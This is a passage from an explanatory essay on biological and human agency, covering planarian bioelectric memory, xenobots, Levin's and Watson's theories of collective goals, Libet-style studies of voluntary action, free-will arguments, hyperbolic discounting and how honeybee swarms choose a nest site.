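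To find where the worms stored the change, Durant and colleagues compared normal-looking treated worms with untreated ones. They found a difference in voltage, but not in several genes that mark heads and tails or in the distribution of dividing stem cells. The inside of a cell is usually negative relative to the outside, and in a normal planarian this voltage difference is smaller at the head than at the tail. The treated worms that went on to grow two heads had a head-like voltage at both ends. A drug that makes cells more negative inside returned about a third of two-headed worms to one head, and those worms stayed one-headed through four more rounds of cutting.

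The persistence is the most secure finding, because all 100 recut worms showed it and an earlier experiment had also found it. Octanol might have side effects, but according to the review *Innexins*, silencing gap-junction genes also produces two-headed worms. The role of voltage is less certain. The dye that measured it reached only the outermost layers of cells, and the researchers concentrated on worms that later grew two heads, so the comparison doesn't show how well the voltage pattern predicts the outcome. But *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes a drug that lowers the voltage difference by opening chloride channels, and it can also produce a second head. Three unrelated side effects are unlikely to have all produced or removed heads.

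Chemical signals also affect whether a piece grows one head or two. *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity reveals tissue polarity contributions* (Cleland, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports two-headed worms produced without a gap-junction blocker, in work independent of Durant's group. In the species *Girardia sinensis*, 36% of one-millimetre pieces cut from large worms grew two heads, but none of about 400 pieces of another species, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, did. Planarians have a gradient of Wnt signalling, a chemical system that promotes tails and is strongest at the tail end. When the researchers used drugs to flatten this gradient in *Girardia* before cutting, more pieces grew two heads. A very short piece spans little of the gradient, so its two ends may be too similar for one to become a head and the other a tail. Cleland and colleagues conclude that several cues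 work in parallel and that species rely on them to different degrees. Voltage could be one of these cues, but nobody has shown exactly how it combines with Wnt.

### Frog cells without a frog

Xenobots are small moving clusters of cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Unlike the flatworm's cells, which rebuild a body much like their ancestors', these cells form a body unlike any their ancestors had. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard used a computer to search for shapes that could move. They then sculpted some of these shapes from embryonic skin and heart muscle, and the beating heart cells pushed the clusters along.

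In 2021, Blackiston and colleagues made a simpler version by cutting out a piece of an early frog embryo that would have become skin and leaving it in a dish. Over several days it rounded into a ball and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs, on its surface. The cilia, which move mucus over a tadpole's skin, drove the ball through the water. The balls could close deep cuts, and groups of them swept loose particles into piles. When the particles were frog cells, some piles developed into new swimming balls.

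Richard Watson, in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, cites swimming clusters of skin cells as an example of behaviour that is not part of the cells' evolutionary history. This is true of the swimming ball, but selection shaped the cilia, and a ball covered in beating cilia will move whether or not it has a goal. Many moving balls will also push particles together by bumping into them. Healing is better evidence of a goal, since it restores something after a disturbance, although embryonic frog skin also heals on a frog. Xenobots do show that the same cells can organise themselves into a very different body when researchers remove their usual neighbours, so a frog's genes alone don't determine what frog cells will build.

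### How small goals might become larger ones

Levin, who led the flatworm research and helped make the xenobots, interprets both as cells joining into a larger agent. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) uses "goal" in an engineer's sense, for a state that a feedback system acts to reach or maintain. A single cell, for example, measures its own acidity, compares it with a set level and corrects any difference. *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) proposes that gap junctions connect many of these loops, spreading the measurement, the set level and the correction across a tissue. The connected cells can then correct errors that none of them could detect alone, such as a missing head.

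Levin defines a self by the scale of the goals it can pursue in space and time, and calls this range its "cognitive light cone". A cell regulating its acidity works over micrometres and minutes, while salamander tissue regrowing a leg works over centimetres and weeks. The larger self can also have memories that belong to none of its parts. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, skin cells touch the lever and gut cells absorb the food, but no single cell has both experiences.

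If researchers move a tadpole's eyes and jaws to the wrong places, the organs travel along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog face. Communication between cells also affects how many bodies form. In *Collective intelligence* (2024), McMillen and Levin describe experiments in which temporary scratches divide the disc of cells in an early bird embryo into islands. Each island organises its own embryo, producing twins or triplets. This supports Levin's claim that communication sets the boundary of an individual, but it doesn't isolate the role of electricity, because a scratch also interrupts chemical and mechanical signals.

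*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) adds a practical criterion based on how little an outsider needs to know about a system's workings to change what it does. An outsider has to alter a clock's mechanism but only has to change a thermostat's setting, and can train an animal or give a person reasons. The flatworm experiments resemble adjusting a thermostat, since the researchers briefly closed some channels and the worm did the complicated work of building a head.

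But octanol is a crude way to change a setting, and the outcome depended on chance. A system with two stable states, such as a light switch, also stays where somebody pushes it, and Durant and colleagues call the worm's voltage pattern a bistable switch. Levin's interpretation would be stronger if researchers could choose from a wide range of body plans and produce the chosen one each time by changing the voltage pattern.

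### Cancer as a return to smaller goals

McMillen and Levin describe cancer as a loss of the communication that makes cells part of a larger self. Cells cut off from their tissue's signals return to gene activity and behaviour that resemble those of single-celled organisms. They divide and migrate as free-living cells might, and the rest of the body becomes just their environment. On this view, a cancer cell still has goals, but they have shrunk from the scale of an organ to that of a cell.

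The more familiar account is that mutations accumulate and the cell lineages that divide fastest crowd out the others. It explains why cancers become more common with age and why they so often carry damaged growth-control genes. The two accounts are compatible, since a mutation might help a lineage spread by cutting its communication with the tissue. They differ on what should happen if somebody restores the communication but leaves the mutations in place. In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin tried something close to this by giving tadpole cells cancer-causing genes and also making the cells more negative inside. Fewer tumour-like growths formed, even though the genes were still active. This is some evidence for Levin's account, though tadpole growths are very different from most human cancers.

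Another of Levin's examples fits less well with the idea that cancer cells fall back on their own individual goals. In some experiments, a tadpole's normal pigment cells start to invade tissue like melanoma, a skin cancer. Chance determines which tadpoles this happens to, but within each tadpole either all the pigment cells convert or none do. Levin takes this as evidence that cells make decisions as a group. If so, these cells became cancer-like while still coordinating with each other.

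### Watson's measure

Watson quantifies how much the larger agent adds to its parts, which Levin's account does not do. Watson measures this against the goals of the parts, so there is no need to decide what the whole is for.

Watson begins with a ball on a hillside. It rolls down until every direction leads up, so it may stop in a shallow dip even though a deeper valley lies beyond the next ridge. Something similar can happen in a system of many parts, where each part tends toward some state but the parts constrain each other. They may settle into an arrangement in which no part can change without making matters worse, even though a much better arrangement exists. Watson calls the conflict that remains "frustration".

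The measure compares the same parts under two organisations. An investigator lets the parts settle with their original connections and adds up the frustration. The investigator then repeats this with altered connections, but still scores the result by the original constraints. If frustration is lower the second time, the reorganised whole is more of an agent than its parts. Random shaking could also free the parts from a poor arrangement, but Watson does not count it as agency, because the system has to accept losses that lead to a better arrangement, and to do that its connections must contain information about the problem.

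A small example shows how this could work. Suppose that four cells, A, B, C and D, can each be type 0 or type 1, and that some pairs have links that are under strain when their types differ. The links A–B and C–D have strength 3, and the links A–C and B–D have strength 1. Frustration is the total strength of the strained links:

$$F = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,[s_i \neq s_j]$$

Here $s_i$ is the type of cell *i*, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between cells *i* and *j*, and the bracket is 1 if the types differ and 0 if they match.

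Suppose A and B are type 1 and C and D are type 0, written 1100. The two weak links are under strain, so *F* = 2. If A switches to type 0, it relieves the link to C but strains the stronger link to B, and *F* rises to 4. Switching any other single cell also raises *F*. If cells switch only when that lowers *F*, they stay at 1100, even though 0000 would have no frustration.

The cells can learn new connections from experience. We start them once from each of the 16 arrangements and let the cell whose switch lowers *F* most go first. They settle at 0000 or 1111 from 14 of the starts and stay stuck at 1100 or 0011 from the other two. After each run, we add 0.5 to the connection between any two cells of the same type and subtract 0.5 if the types differ. This is a Hebbian rule, like the one that may explain how neurons learned Pong. After all 16 runs, the A–B and C–D connections have each gained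 8, because the cells in each pair always ended as the same type. Each connection between the two pairs has gained (14 − 2) × 0.5, or 6.

When the cells return to 1100 with the learned connections in place, A's connection to B has strength 3 + 8 = 11 and favours staying at type 1. A's connections to C and D have strengths 1 + 6 = 7 and 0 + 6 = 6, which total 13 and favour switching. A therefore switches, and the original frustration rises from 2 to 4. B now differs from all three of the others, so it switches too, and the original frustration falls to 0. Averaged over the 16 starts, frustration at rest drops from 0.25 to 0.

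The learning worked because the cells reached good arrangements more often than bad ones. Watson reports that this is generally true when constraints hold between pairs. Where it isn't, the same rule would entrench bad arrangements. The four cells also only returned to a state they had already visited. Watson thinks real problem-solving requires finding good arrangements that are new, which larger simulated networks have done. In one simulation, self-interested individuals who could adjust how much attention they paid to each relationship ended up with higher total welfare, after passing through states where it was lower.

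For bodies, the measure depends on what we take cells' goals to be. Watson suggests survival and reproduction, and notes that single cells don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that last for decades on dry land. By that standard, a body does very well for its cells, and a tumour is like the shallow dip, because each division benefits a lineage until the body dies and the lineage dies with it. But a total can hide losses to individual cells, since many embryonic cells die on schedule and most neurons never divide again. Watson's evidence also comes from computer models, and measuring frustration among the cells of a real worm would be much harder.

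### Direction from above

Watson and Levin explain how a whole acquires goals from its parts. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that direction comes from larger structures, which they call fields, that enclose the parts. For example, polarised light from the sky guides a dung beetle as it rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line and returns to that line after an obstacle. When researchers put small shields on beetles' heads to block their view of the sky, the beetles got lost. The beetle's brain is necessary, but it contains no information about which way is "away".

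Babcock and McShea apply the same reasoning to embryos. Genes and proteins let a cell respond, but they sit deep inside it and carry no information about where in the body it should go. That information comes from chemical gradients that stretch across many cells and steer a cell back if it strays. They count guidance as agency when the guiding field, here the gradient, and what it guides are both inside the same organism. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current is being directed but isn't acting as an agent, whereas one who swims out to escape noisy children is, because the guiding desire is part of the swimmer.

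The Wnt gradient in *Girardia* is the kind of field Babcock and McShea describe, and flattening it did cause mistakes. Their theory also explains why a cell can help build a worm without representing the whole worm. However, the cells produce the gradient and have to restore it after an amputation. Calling the gradient the source of direction doesn't explain how the cells rebuild it correctly, which is the question Levin and Watson try to address. Xenobots raise a similar difficulty, because their cells lack the surrounding embryo that would normally guide them. Babcock and McShea could reply that the ball of cells develops its own fields, but then the direction again comes from the cells.

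Their notion of goal-directedness is also very broad. They accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom, but they deny that the rock is an agent.

### Is there a research programme?

DiFrisco and Gawne regard explanations by agency as circular. They argue that a goal explains an outcome only if scientists can detect the goal separately from the outcome. Otherwise, when a stem cell fails to mature and dies, scientists can't tell whether death was its goal. Defining a goal as whatever state a system reliably returns to doesn't solve this problem, since animals reliably approach death from many starting points. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing also doesn't help predict when healing will fail. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to explain apparent choices as multistability, in which a system can move between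 several stable states, as some ordinary chemical reactions do.

They also object to the idea that the organism as a whole controls its parts. An experimenter can alter a protein, a voltage or a temperature and observe the effect, but cannot alter the whole while leaving every part alone. And they reject the argument that human agency must have existed in lesser degrees all the way back to bacteria. Birds evolved flight gradually from dinosaurs that could not fly, but saying that those dinosaurs flew a little would be unhelpful.

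In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken a phenomenon for a rival explanation. He compares agency to melting. Physicists can describe melting ice as hydrogen bonds breaking, but they still find the concept of melting useful. Natural selection doesn't replace an account of agency either. It explains why hares flee from foxes, but not when a particular hare will turn, or how it weighs the terrain against its own tiredness. Ball agrees that agency has mechanisms and that some of its advocates have written as if it didn't.

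This is a good defence of the word, but it does not supply the predictions that DiFrisco and Gawne ask for. McMillen and Levin come closer by saying that goal language should be judged by whether it improves prediction and control and leads to new discoveries. The flatworm experiments are the best available case. Durant's group looked for a stored body plan in worms that others would have dismissed as unaffected, and found a voltage pattern that was present before the cut. This pattern is the kind of detectable feature, separate from the outcome, that DiFrisco and Gawne said was missing. The next step would be to measure the voltage in a new batch of normal-looking worms, predict which will grow two heads, and then cut them.

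Even a perfect score would be consistent with DiFrisco and Gawne's preferred description, because a voltage pattern with two stable states is a standard example of multistability. As they claim, biologists can still explain the results by a mechanism, without agency. But their claim that agency has no potential to advance experiments now looks too strong, since the idea of a stored goal may have suggested this experiment.

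### The four tests

Here the boundary is the surface of a planarian fragment, and the disturbance is a cut. The fragment passes the goal test because many different starting pieces can each regrow into a complete worm. Levin describes the clearest example of reaching the same end by a different route, which comes from developing kidneys. About ten cells normally surround each tubule, but when researchers made the cells far larger, a single cell bent around itself to form a tubule of the same diameter. Planarian tissue treated with octanol can still pass the test, but the end it reaches is a worm with two heads.

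The result of the prediction test depends on the cut. Someone who knows what a complete worm looks like can predict the outcome of most amputations without knowing anything about Wnt or voltage. But that knowledge is not enough to predict how very short pieces of *Girardia* will regrow. Two heads grew on 40% of one-millimetre pieces from large worms, 25% from medium worms and none from small worms. The Wnt gradient is less steep in larger worms, so this pattern can be predicted from the chemistry but not from the goal of a complete worm.

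The fragment passes the whole-over-parts test in the ordinary sense, because no isolated cell can restore a worm's proportions. It also does well on the own-standards test, because the tissue maintains itself. Researchers caused the change to two heads, but they did not have to keep intervening to preserve it. Xenobots do worse on this test. They heal, but swimming and piling up particles are achievements only by observers' standards, at least until someone shows that a xenobot changes its behaviour to keep doing them.

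A single body cell has goals, such as keeping its acidity steady, and does about as well as a bacterium on the goal, prediction and whole-over-parts tests. Its standards are harder to assign. A healthy cell keeps itself alive, but it will also stop dividing or destroy itself when the body signals it to. A cancer cell doesn't respond to many of those signals, so it may meet the standard of its own survival and growth while failing the body's.

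## A person deciding, and the brain activity beneath the decision

When somebody raises a hand to vote, neurons in the motor cortex excite neurons in the spinal cord, which make the muscles contract. If that chain is enough to raise the hand, it is hard to see what the person's decision contributes. Neuroscientists have tested whether the brain starts a movement before the person decides to make it. Philosophers have raised a problem that would remain even if the decision came first.

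### Libet's clock

Electrical activity over the top of the head builds up slowly for a second or so before people move of their own accord. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this "readiness potential" in 1965. It is too faint to measure reliably before a single movement, so researchers line up recordings from many movements and average them.

The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the build-up starts before or after the conscious decision. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues reported data from five students, who watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. In series of 40 movements that all felt spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550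 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before. The brain activity thus preceded the urge by about 350 milliseconds. The gap was about 800 milliseconds in series where students had planned some of the movements in advance.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously. Many readers took this as evidence against free will, but Libet did not. As *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* explains, he thought a person could still consciously veto the act.

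The students also used the clock to time other events, which gives some idea of its accuracy. They timed a faint pulse on the skin about 50 milliseconds too early, and they reported moving about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Errors of that size can't explain a gap of 350 milliseconds, but much larger ones are possible. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man whose implant detected his intention to close his hand and then stimulated his muscles to close it. On the same kind of clock, he timed his hand movements about 455 milliseconds too early. Neurons in his motor cortex began to fire more, on average, 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention to move, though the method could not resolve differences much smaller than a tenth of a second. His paralysis and long training with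 the implant may have affected his sense of time, so his results might not apply to other people.

Another problem is that the students were timing only their choice of exactly when to move. As *The performance of mind* points out, they had consciously decided to move when they agreed to follow the instructions.

### Noise that drifts to a threshold

Libet's argument assumes that the start of the readiness potential is the start of a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that it may be the start of nothing in particular. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when it happens to cross a threshold:

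$$dx = (I - kx)\,dt + c\,\xi\sqrt{dt}$$

Here *x* is the level of activity, *I* is a weak, constant push toward moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and *c* sets the size of the random noise ξ. The published values are *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, activity would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. This is below the threshold, so the person would never move. Noise typically carries activity about 0.1 above or below that level, so activity eventually crosses the threshold, at a moment nobody could predict from the push alone.

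The slow build-up then comes from the averaging. Suppose someone recorded the height of the sea in the seconds before each wave came over a harbour wall. The average of those recordings would show the water rising toward the top of the wall, even if the sea had been rising and falling at random.

Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings closely reproduced the average shape of the readiness potential in 14 people. They also tested a new prediction by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to press a button at once. If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it happens to be near the threshold. The fastest responses followed a readiness-like build-up that began before the click, even though people could not predict when the click would come.

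On this account, the decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People in the experiment reported their urge at about the same time, so most of Libet's gap disappears. Other models can produce a similar curve, including one in which activity climbs steadily from the start of each trial. The noise model therefore doesn't rule out an unconscious decision, but it removes the need to assume one.

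### Choices between charities

A student's choice to flex a wrist matters to few people. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared choices like this with choices that had consequences. Participants first rated 50 causes. In some blocks, they then pressed a left or right key to choose which of two charities should receive $1,000. In other blocks, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed.

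The researchers analysed data from 18 participants and found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but none before the deliberate choices. A later signal, which reflects preparation of a particular hand, looked the same in both conditions.

Deliberate choices took 2.3 seconds on average and arbitrary ones 1.0, which might have distorted the comparison. But the difference in brain activity remained when the researchers compared only each person's quicker deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. The evidence that the readiness potential was completely absent before deliberate choices is weaker. One statistical test was inconclusive, and 5 of the 18 participants individually showed a downward trend before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that the potential may only have been much smaller. *Tracing the neural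 trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting studies that found a larger readiness potential before deliberate actions.

Deliberate choices could still have causes in the brain. Maoz and colleagues expect such choices to have other neural precursors, and they did not measure when participants became aware of deciding. Fong and colleagues found a likely precursor in 49 adults who chose balloon colours for an imaginary party. Some balloons offered two colours and others only one, and participants pressed the same key as soon as they had settled on a colour. A signal over the back of the head rose faster before quick decisions than before slow ones but reached about the same level in both, as expected if something accumulates until it reaches a threshold. This pattern was the same whether or not participants had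 a choice of colour.

Together, these studies suggest that brains may use similar mechanisms for trivial and serious choices, but with different inputs. Noise can determine the choice when nothing favours one option, but when a person prefers one charity, that preference largely determines the choice. Choosing a balloon is hardly a serious decision, though, so the experiment should be repeated with choices that people care about.

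### Asking people before they move

Instead of using Libet's clock, researchers can interrupt people and ask what they were about to do. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, told participants to press a key when they liked, but to stop if they heard a tone and say whether they had been preparing to press. In the 20 people whose brain activity they analysed, the readiness potential before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" answers. The data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The potential did build up in trials where people failed to stop in time. Adding those trials to the "yes" group created an apparent link between the potential and awareness, which may explain why earlier studies had found one.

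Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, got a different result with a richer task. Their participants typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. A tone sometimes interrupted them between words, and they said whether they had been about to type another word and, if so, which one. Across two experiments with 51 people, participants became more likely to answer "yes" than "no" over a second before the estimated start of the next word. In the 26 people with usable brain recordings, a readiness-like signal was stronger before "yes" answers than before "no" answers.

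If people can be aware of an intention a full second ahead, Libet's students may have reported only the last and most noticeable stage of their intention. But the tone prevents the action, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate when each word would have begun. The signal was also larger before the tone than before uninterrupted typing, although it should have been smaller. The two studies may disagree because a particular word gives people something definite to be aware of, while a key press at no particular time does not. *Tuning into the brain* draws on five earlier experiments to suggest a third possibility, that people partly base their reports of intending on signals like the readiness potential, in which case asking people about an intention helps to produce their report of one.

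### Does an intention have any work left to do?

Better timing would not settle the philosophical problem. Suppose that Maria, a participant in the charity experiment, presses the left key because she intends to fund a malaria charity. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument, most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), which seems to show that her intention did nothing:

1. The movement of Maria's finger is a physical event, and every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here it is a pattern of firing neurons.
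2. Maria's intention depends on that pattern but is not identical to it.
3. An event with one sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, unless it is a case like that of a victim whom two assassins shoot at once.
4. Intentions and neural patterns are not like two assassins, who act independently of each other.

It follows that the intention did not cause the movement. Kim meant the argument to challenge the second premise, that the intention is distinct from any physical state of Maria's brain, rather than to persuade people of this conclusion. If the intention simply is a physical state of her brain, it causes whatever that state causes. Many philosophers had accepted the second premise because different neural patterns could realise the same intention, so that a person with any one of those patterns would have the intention.

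Christian List and Peter Menzies answered in 2009 by asking what a cause is. On their account, a cause makes the difference to its effect. If the cause is present, the effect occurs, and if the cause is absent, the effect does not, where we consider only the situations most like the actual one. Suppose that Maria's brain could have been in any of four states:

| Neural pattern | Charity Maria intends to fund | Key she presses |
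|---|---|---|
| N1 (the actual one) | Malaria | Left |
| N2 | Malaria | Left |
| N3 | Malaria | Left |
| N4 | The other charity | Right |

If N1 had not occurred, the most similar alternative would have been N2 or N3, and Maria would still have pressed the left key. N1 was therefore sufficient for the press but didn't make the difference. If Maria had not intended to fund the malaria charity, her brain would have been in state N4, and she would have pressed the right key, so her intention did make the difference. Kim's third premise fails if "cause" means a difference-maker, because a neural state can be sufficient for an action while an intention makes the difference to it.

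Whether the intention or the specific neural activity made the difference depends on which effect is being explained. If N2 would have led to a press 30 milliseconds later, then N1 made the difference to the exact time of the press, and the intention did not. Something similar may be true of Libet's students. Their decision to take part explains why they moved at all, and noise may explain why they moved when they did.

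List and Menzies assume that the neural pattern most similar to N1 realises the same intention. This is plausible, since neurons fire irregularly and people can still do what they intend, but it is an empirical assumption that could be false in a given case. If a tiny change in N1 would have changed Maria's intention, the neural pattern made the difference too.

A reductionist can also offer a broader neural cause, "N1 or N2 or N3", which makes as much difference as the intention does. List and Menzies could ask what those patterns have in common besides realising the intention. If neuroscientists found a shared physical feature, such as activity above a threshold in one region, the intention might be that feature. That would support reduction, but Maria's intention would still have caused her finger to move.

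Kim's deeper objection is that a cause must produce its effect, as one billiard ball moves another, and that making a difference is not enough. A gardener's failure to water the roses makes the difference to their death without producing anything. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues for a broader view of causation in the brain, on which behaviour depends mainly on what neural activity means to the organism and much less on its exact biochemical details. This seems right for most purposes. To know what would have led Maria to choose differently, we need to know her reasons, and a complete list of her neurons' spikes would not reveal them without a great deal of interpretation. But Potter's argument doesn't show that intentions exert a force of their own, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks causation requires one.

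### Sapolsky and Mitchell on free will

In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody has free will. He thinks the origin of an intention matters much more than its timing, so he does not rest his case on Libet's work. On his account, Maria's choice depended on the state of her neurons a second earlier, which depended on her hormones that morning, her adolescence, her upbringing, her genes and the culture that shaped her parents. She did not control the early causes, and each later one followed from those before it. Sapolsky challenges defenders of free will to find a neuron whose activity is independent of this history, and concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise. He accepts that society may still restrain dangerous people, much as a mechanic takes a car with faulty brakes off the road. Many philosophers reply that control does not require freedom from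 causes. They argue that a person who acts on reasons differs from one who acts during a seizure, even if both have a history. Sapolsky accepts that difference but thinks it is too small to justify punishment.

In *Free Agents* (2023), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell defends agency by arguing that physics does not fix everything in advance, and that evolution produced organisms whose organisation determines much of what low-level physics leaves open. He also argues that neural patterns have their effects because of what they mean to the animal, such as food or danger, and that people can reflect on their own reasons. Potter, whose doctoral work Mitchell supervised, adds a model of deliberation in which several actions are physically possible and the person still controls which one occurs. The standard objection is that if Maria could have done otherwise with exactly the same reasons, luck explains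 what she did. The experiments make this objection harder to answer, because noise seems to matter most when people don't care which option they take and least when they have strong reasons, which is when responsibility usually matters.

Sapolsky and Mitchell disagree mainly about whether people deserve praise or blame and whether the future is open. An agent, in the sense used here, need not deserve praise or blame or have an open future. Even if Sapolsky is right about Maria's history, she registered the names of two charities, wanted one of them to have the money and pressed the key that would give it the money.

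### One agent or several?

So far, Maria has been a single agent who wants one thing. People often want incompatible things, and what they want can change in a predictable way as a temptation gets closer. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this by the way people discount delayed rewards. In many experiments, the value of a reward to people and animals falls roughly along a hyperbola:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

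*A* is the reward's value when it arrives, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures impatience. Suppose someone values an evening's drinking at 60 and a clear head the next day at 100, and that *k* is 1 per day.

| When the person compares them | Drinking | Clear head |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 60/4 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Half a day before | 60/1.5 = 40 | 100/2.5 = 40 |
| That evening | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 |

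The person sincerely plans to stay sober, is undecided by that morning, and drinks in the evening, though nothing has changed except the time. If value instead halved with each day of delay, drinking would be worth more than staying sober both in the evening (60 to 50) and three days before (7.5 to 6.25), so the preference would never reverse.

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie describes a person as a population of competing interests that bargain over time. Monday's self can restrict Friday's, for example by keeping no alcohol in the house, or it can adopt a rule. Each evening's self would like to drink tonight and have all the later selves abstain. But if the person sees tonight as a precedent, drinking now also puts the later evenings at risk. Over three evenings, drinking is worth 60 + 30 + 20 = 110 and staying sober is worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 = 108.3, so the person drinks. If a fourth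 evening also depends on the choice, the totals are 125 for drinking and 128.3 for staying sober, so the person abstains. This also explains why people look for exceptions. If tonight is a birthday and doesn't count as a precedent, only tonight's values matter, and drinking is worth more, at 60 against 50.

The philosopher Michael Bratman doubted this reasoning because staying sober tonight does not cause anyone to stay sober tomorrow, and treating it as if it did looks like wishful thinking. Ainslie can answer that people learn what they are like by watching what they do, so a lapse gives them a reason to expect more lapses, and that expectation affects their later choices.

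In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that an intention for the future is more than a strong desire. Someone who makes a plan on Monday to visit a sister on Saturday stops considering invitations that would conflict with the visit, works out how to get there, and doesn't reopen the question without a good reason. Monday's intention refers to Saturday's trip, and on Saturday the person carries out what they settled on Monday. For Bratman, such links help to make someone one agent over time. In later work, he applied the same idea to people acting together.

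A plan can also help a person resist temptation. Bratman suggests asking how one would feel about the choice afterwards. If the drinker expects to regret giving in and to be glad of having held out, he has a reason to keep to the plan even while the drink seems better. Critics have replied that forming a plan can't by itself create a reason to follow it, because then people could justify any foolish project by deciding on it. Bratman accepts that plans should give way to good enough reasons, so the dispute is over how much weight a plan deserves when the reasons are closely balanced.

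On present evidence, Ainslie's interests look more like phases of one agent, held together to varying degrees by planning, than like separate subagents. The evening's interest in drinking is flexible enough to be a subagent, since the person will go to a bar if there is no alcohol at home. But it shares its memory, beliefs and body with Monday's interest in sobriety. A single agent with a hyperbolic discount curve would show the same reversal, and adding up that agent's valuations also explains the effect of grouping four evenings together. Describing the interests as bargaining is most useful for predicting what happens when trust breaks down, as when one lapse leads to a binge.

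### The four tests, and what deliberation adds

If we treat the whole person as the system, over days or years, we can easily disturb it by blocking a route. A traveller whose train is cancelled takes a bus, borrows a car or joins the meeting by phone. These actions have little in common physically, but each lets the traveller attend the meeting, so the traveller passes the goal test.

In the charity experiment, participants' earlier ratings predicted 99% of their easy deliberate choices and 83% of the hard ones, but only about half of the arbitrary ones, which is no better than guessing. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds ahead, and were right about 60% of the time. Those presses were arbitrary, so it isn't fair to compare that figure with the ratings' accuracy on deliberate choices. Still, when people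 have reasons for a choice, asking them what they value is an inexpensive and accurate way to predict it, and no brain-based method has done as well on choices of that kind.

A person also passes the whole-over-parts test. Maria had to read two names, recall what the charities do, compare them and move the correct hand. No single neuron or brain region could do all of that. The same holds over time, since a person can learn a language but could not do so in any single evening.

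People set many of their own standards, though they take many others from parents, employers and customs. The own-standards test is difficult here because a person's standards can conflict, as the drinker's do on Monday and Friday. Plans help determine which standard represents the person, and people can revise their plans on reflection.

A bacterium and a flatworm fragment pass some of these tests without deliberating. A person can deliberate, weighing reasons for and against an action before choosing it, and so can respond to an argument as well as to a stimulus. If Maria learned that the malaria charity had wasted its last donation, she might change her choice even though the keys still worked the same way. She could also ask whether she ought to care about the charity at all. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* similarly argues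 that the decisions we hold people responsible for are meaningful and often take longer than a key press.

People don't always report their own reasons accurately. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. A better test of deliberation than asking people to explain their choices is to change the reasons before they choose. If a relevant fact changes what people choose and an irrelevant one doesn't, their reasons are affecting their choices.

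## A honeybee colony, and whether natural selection has goals

A honeybee colony consists of a queen, up to about 50,000 workers (her daughters) and, in summer, some males. A worker can fly several kilometres, learn where the flowers are and find her way home, so there is a much stronger case for calling her an agent than for calling a neuron one. Yet biologists often describe the whole colony as a single animal, or superorganism. The best evidence for this comes from how a colony chooses where to live.

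### How a swarm finds a home

In late spring or early summer, the queen and about half the workers leave the hive to a daughter queen and gather in a cluster on a nearby branch. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described what happens next in a 2006 article for American Scientist. A few hundred scouts search for hollow trees while the other workers wait. A good cavity holds more than 20 litres and has an entrance smaller than 30 square centimetres. A scout that finds an acceptable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back and runs again. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. At first the dances advertise many sites, but after some hours or days nearly all advertise the same one, and the swarm flies there.

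Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested whether swarms choose the best site available, working on Appledore Island, Maine, where there are few trees to distract the scouts. Each swarm could choose from five nest boxes with equally small entrances. One box held 40 litres and the others 15, a size that swarms will accept if they find nothing better. The researchers put the large box in a different place in each of five trials, and four of the five swarms chose it. If swarms chose at random, the probability of that result would be 0.0064. In two of the trials, scouts found the large box about four hours after they had found a small one.

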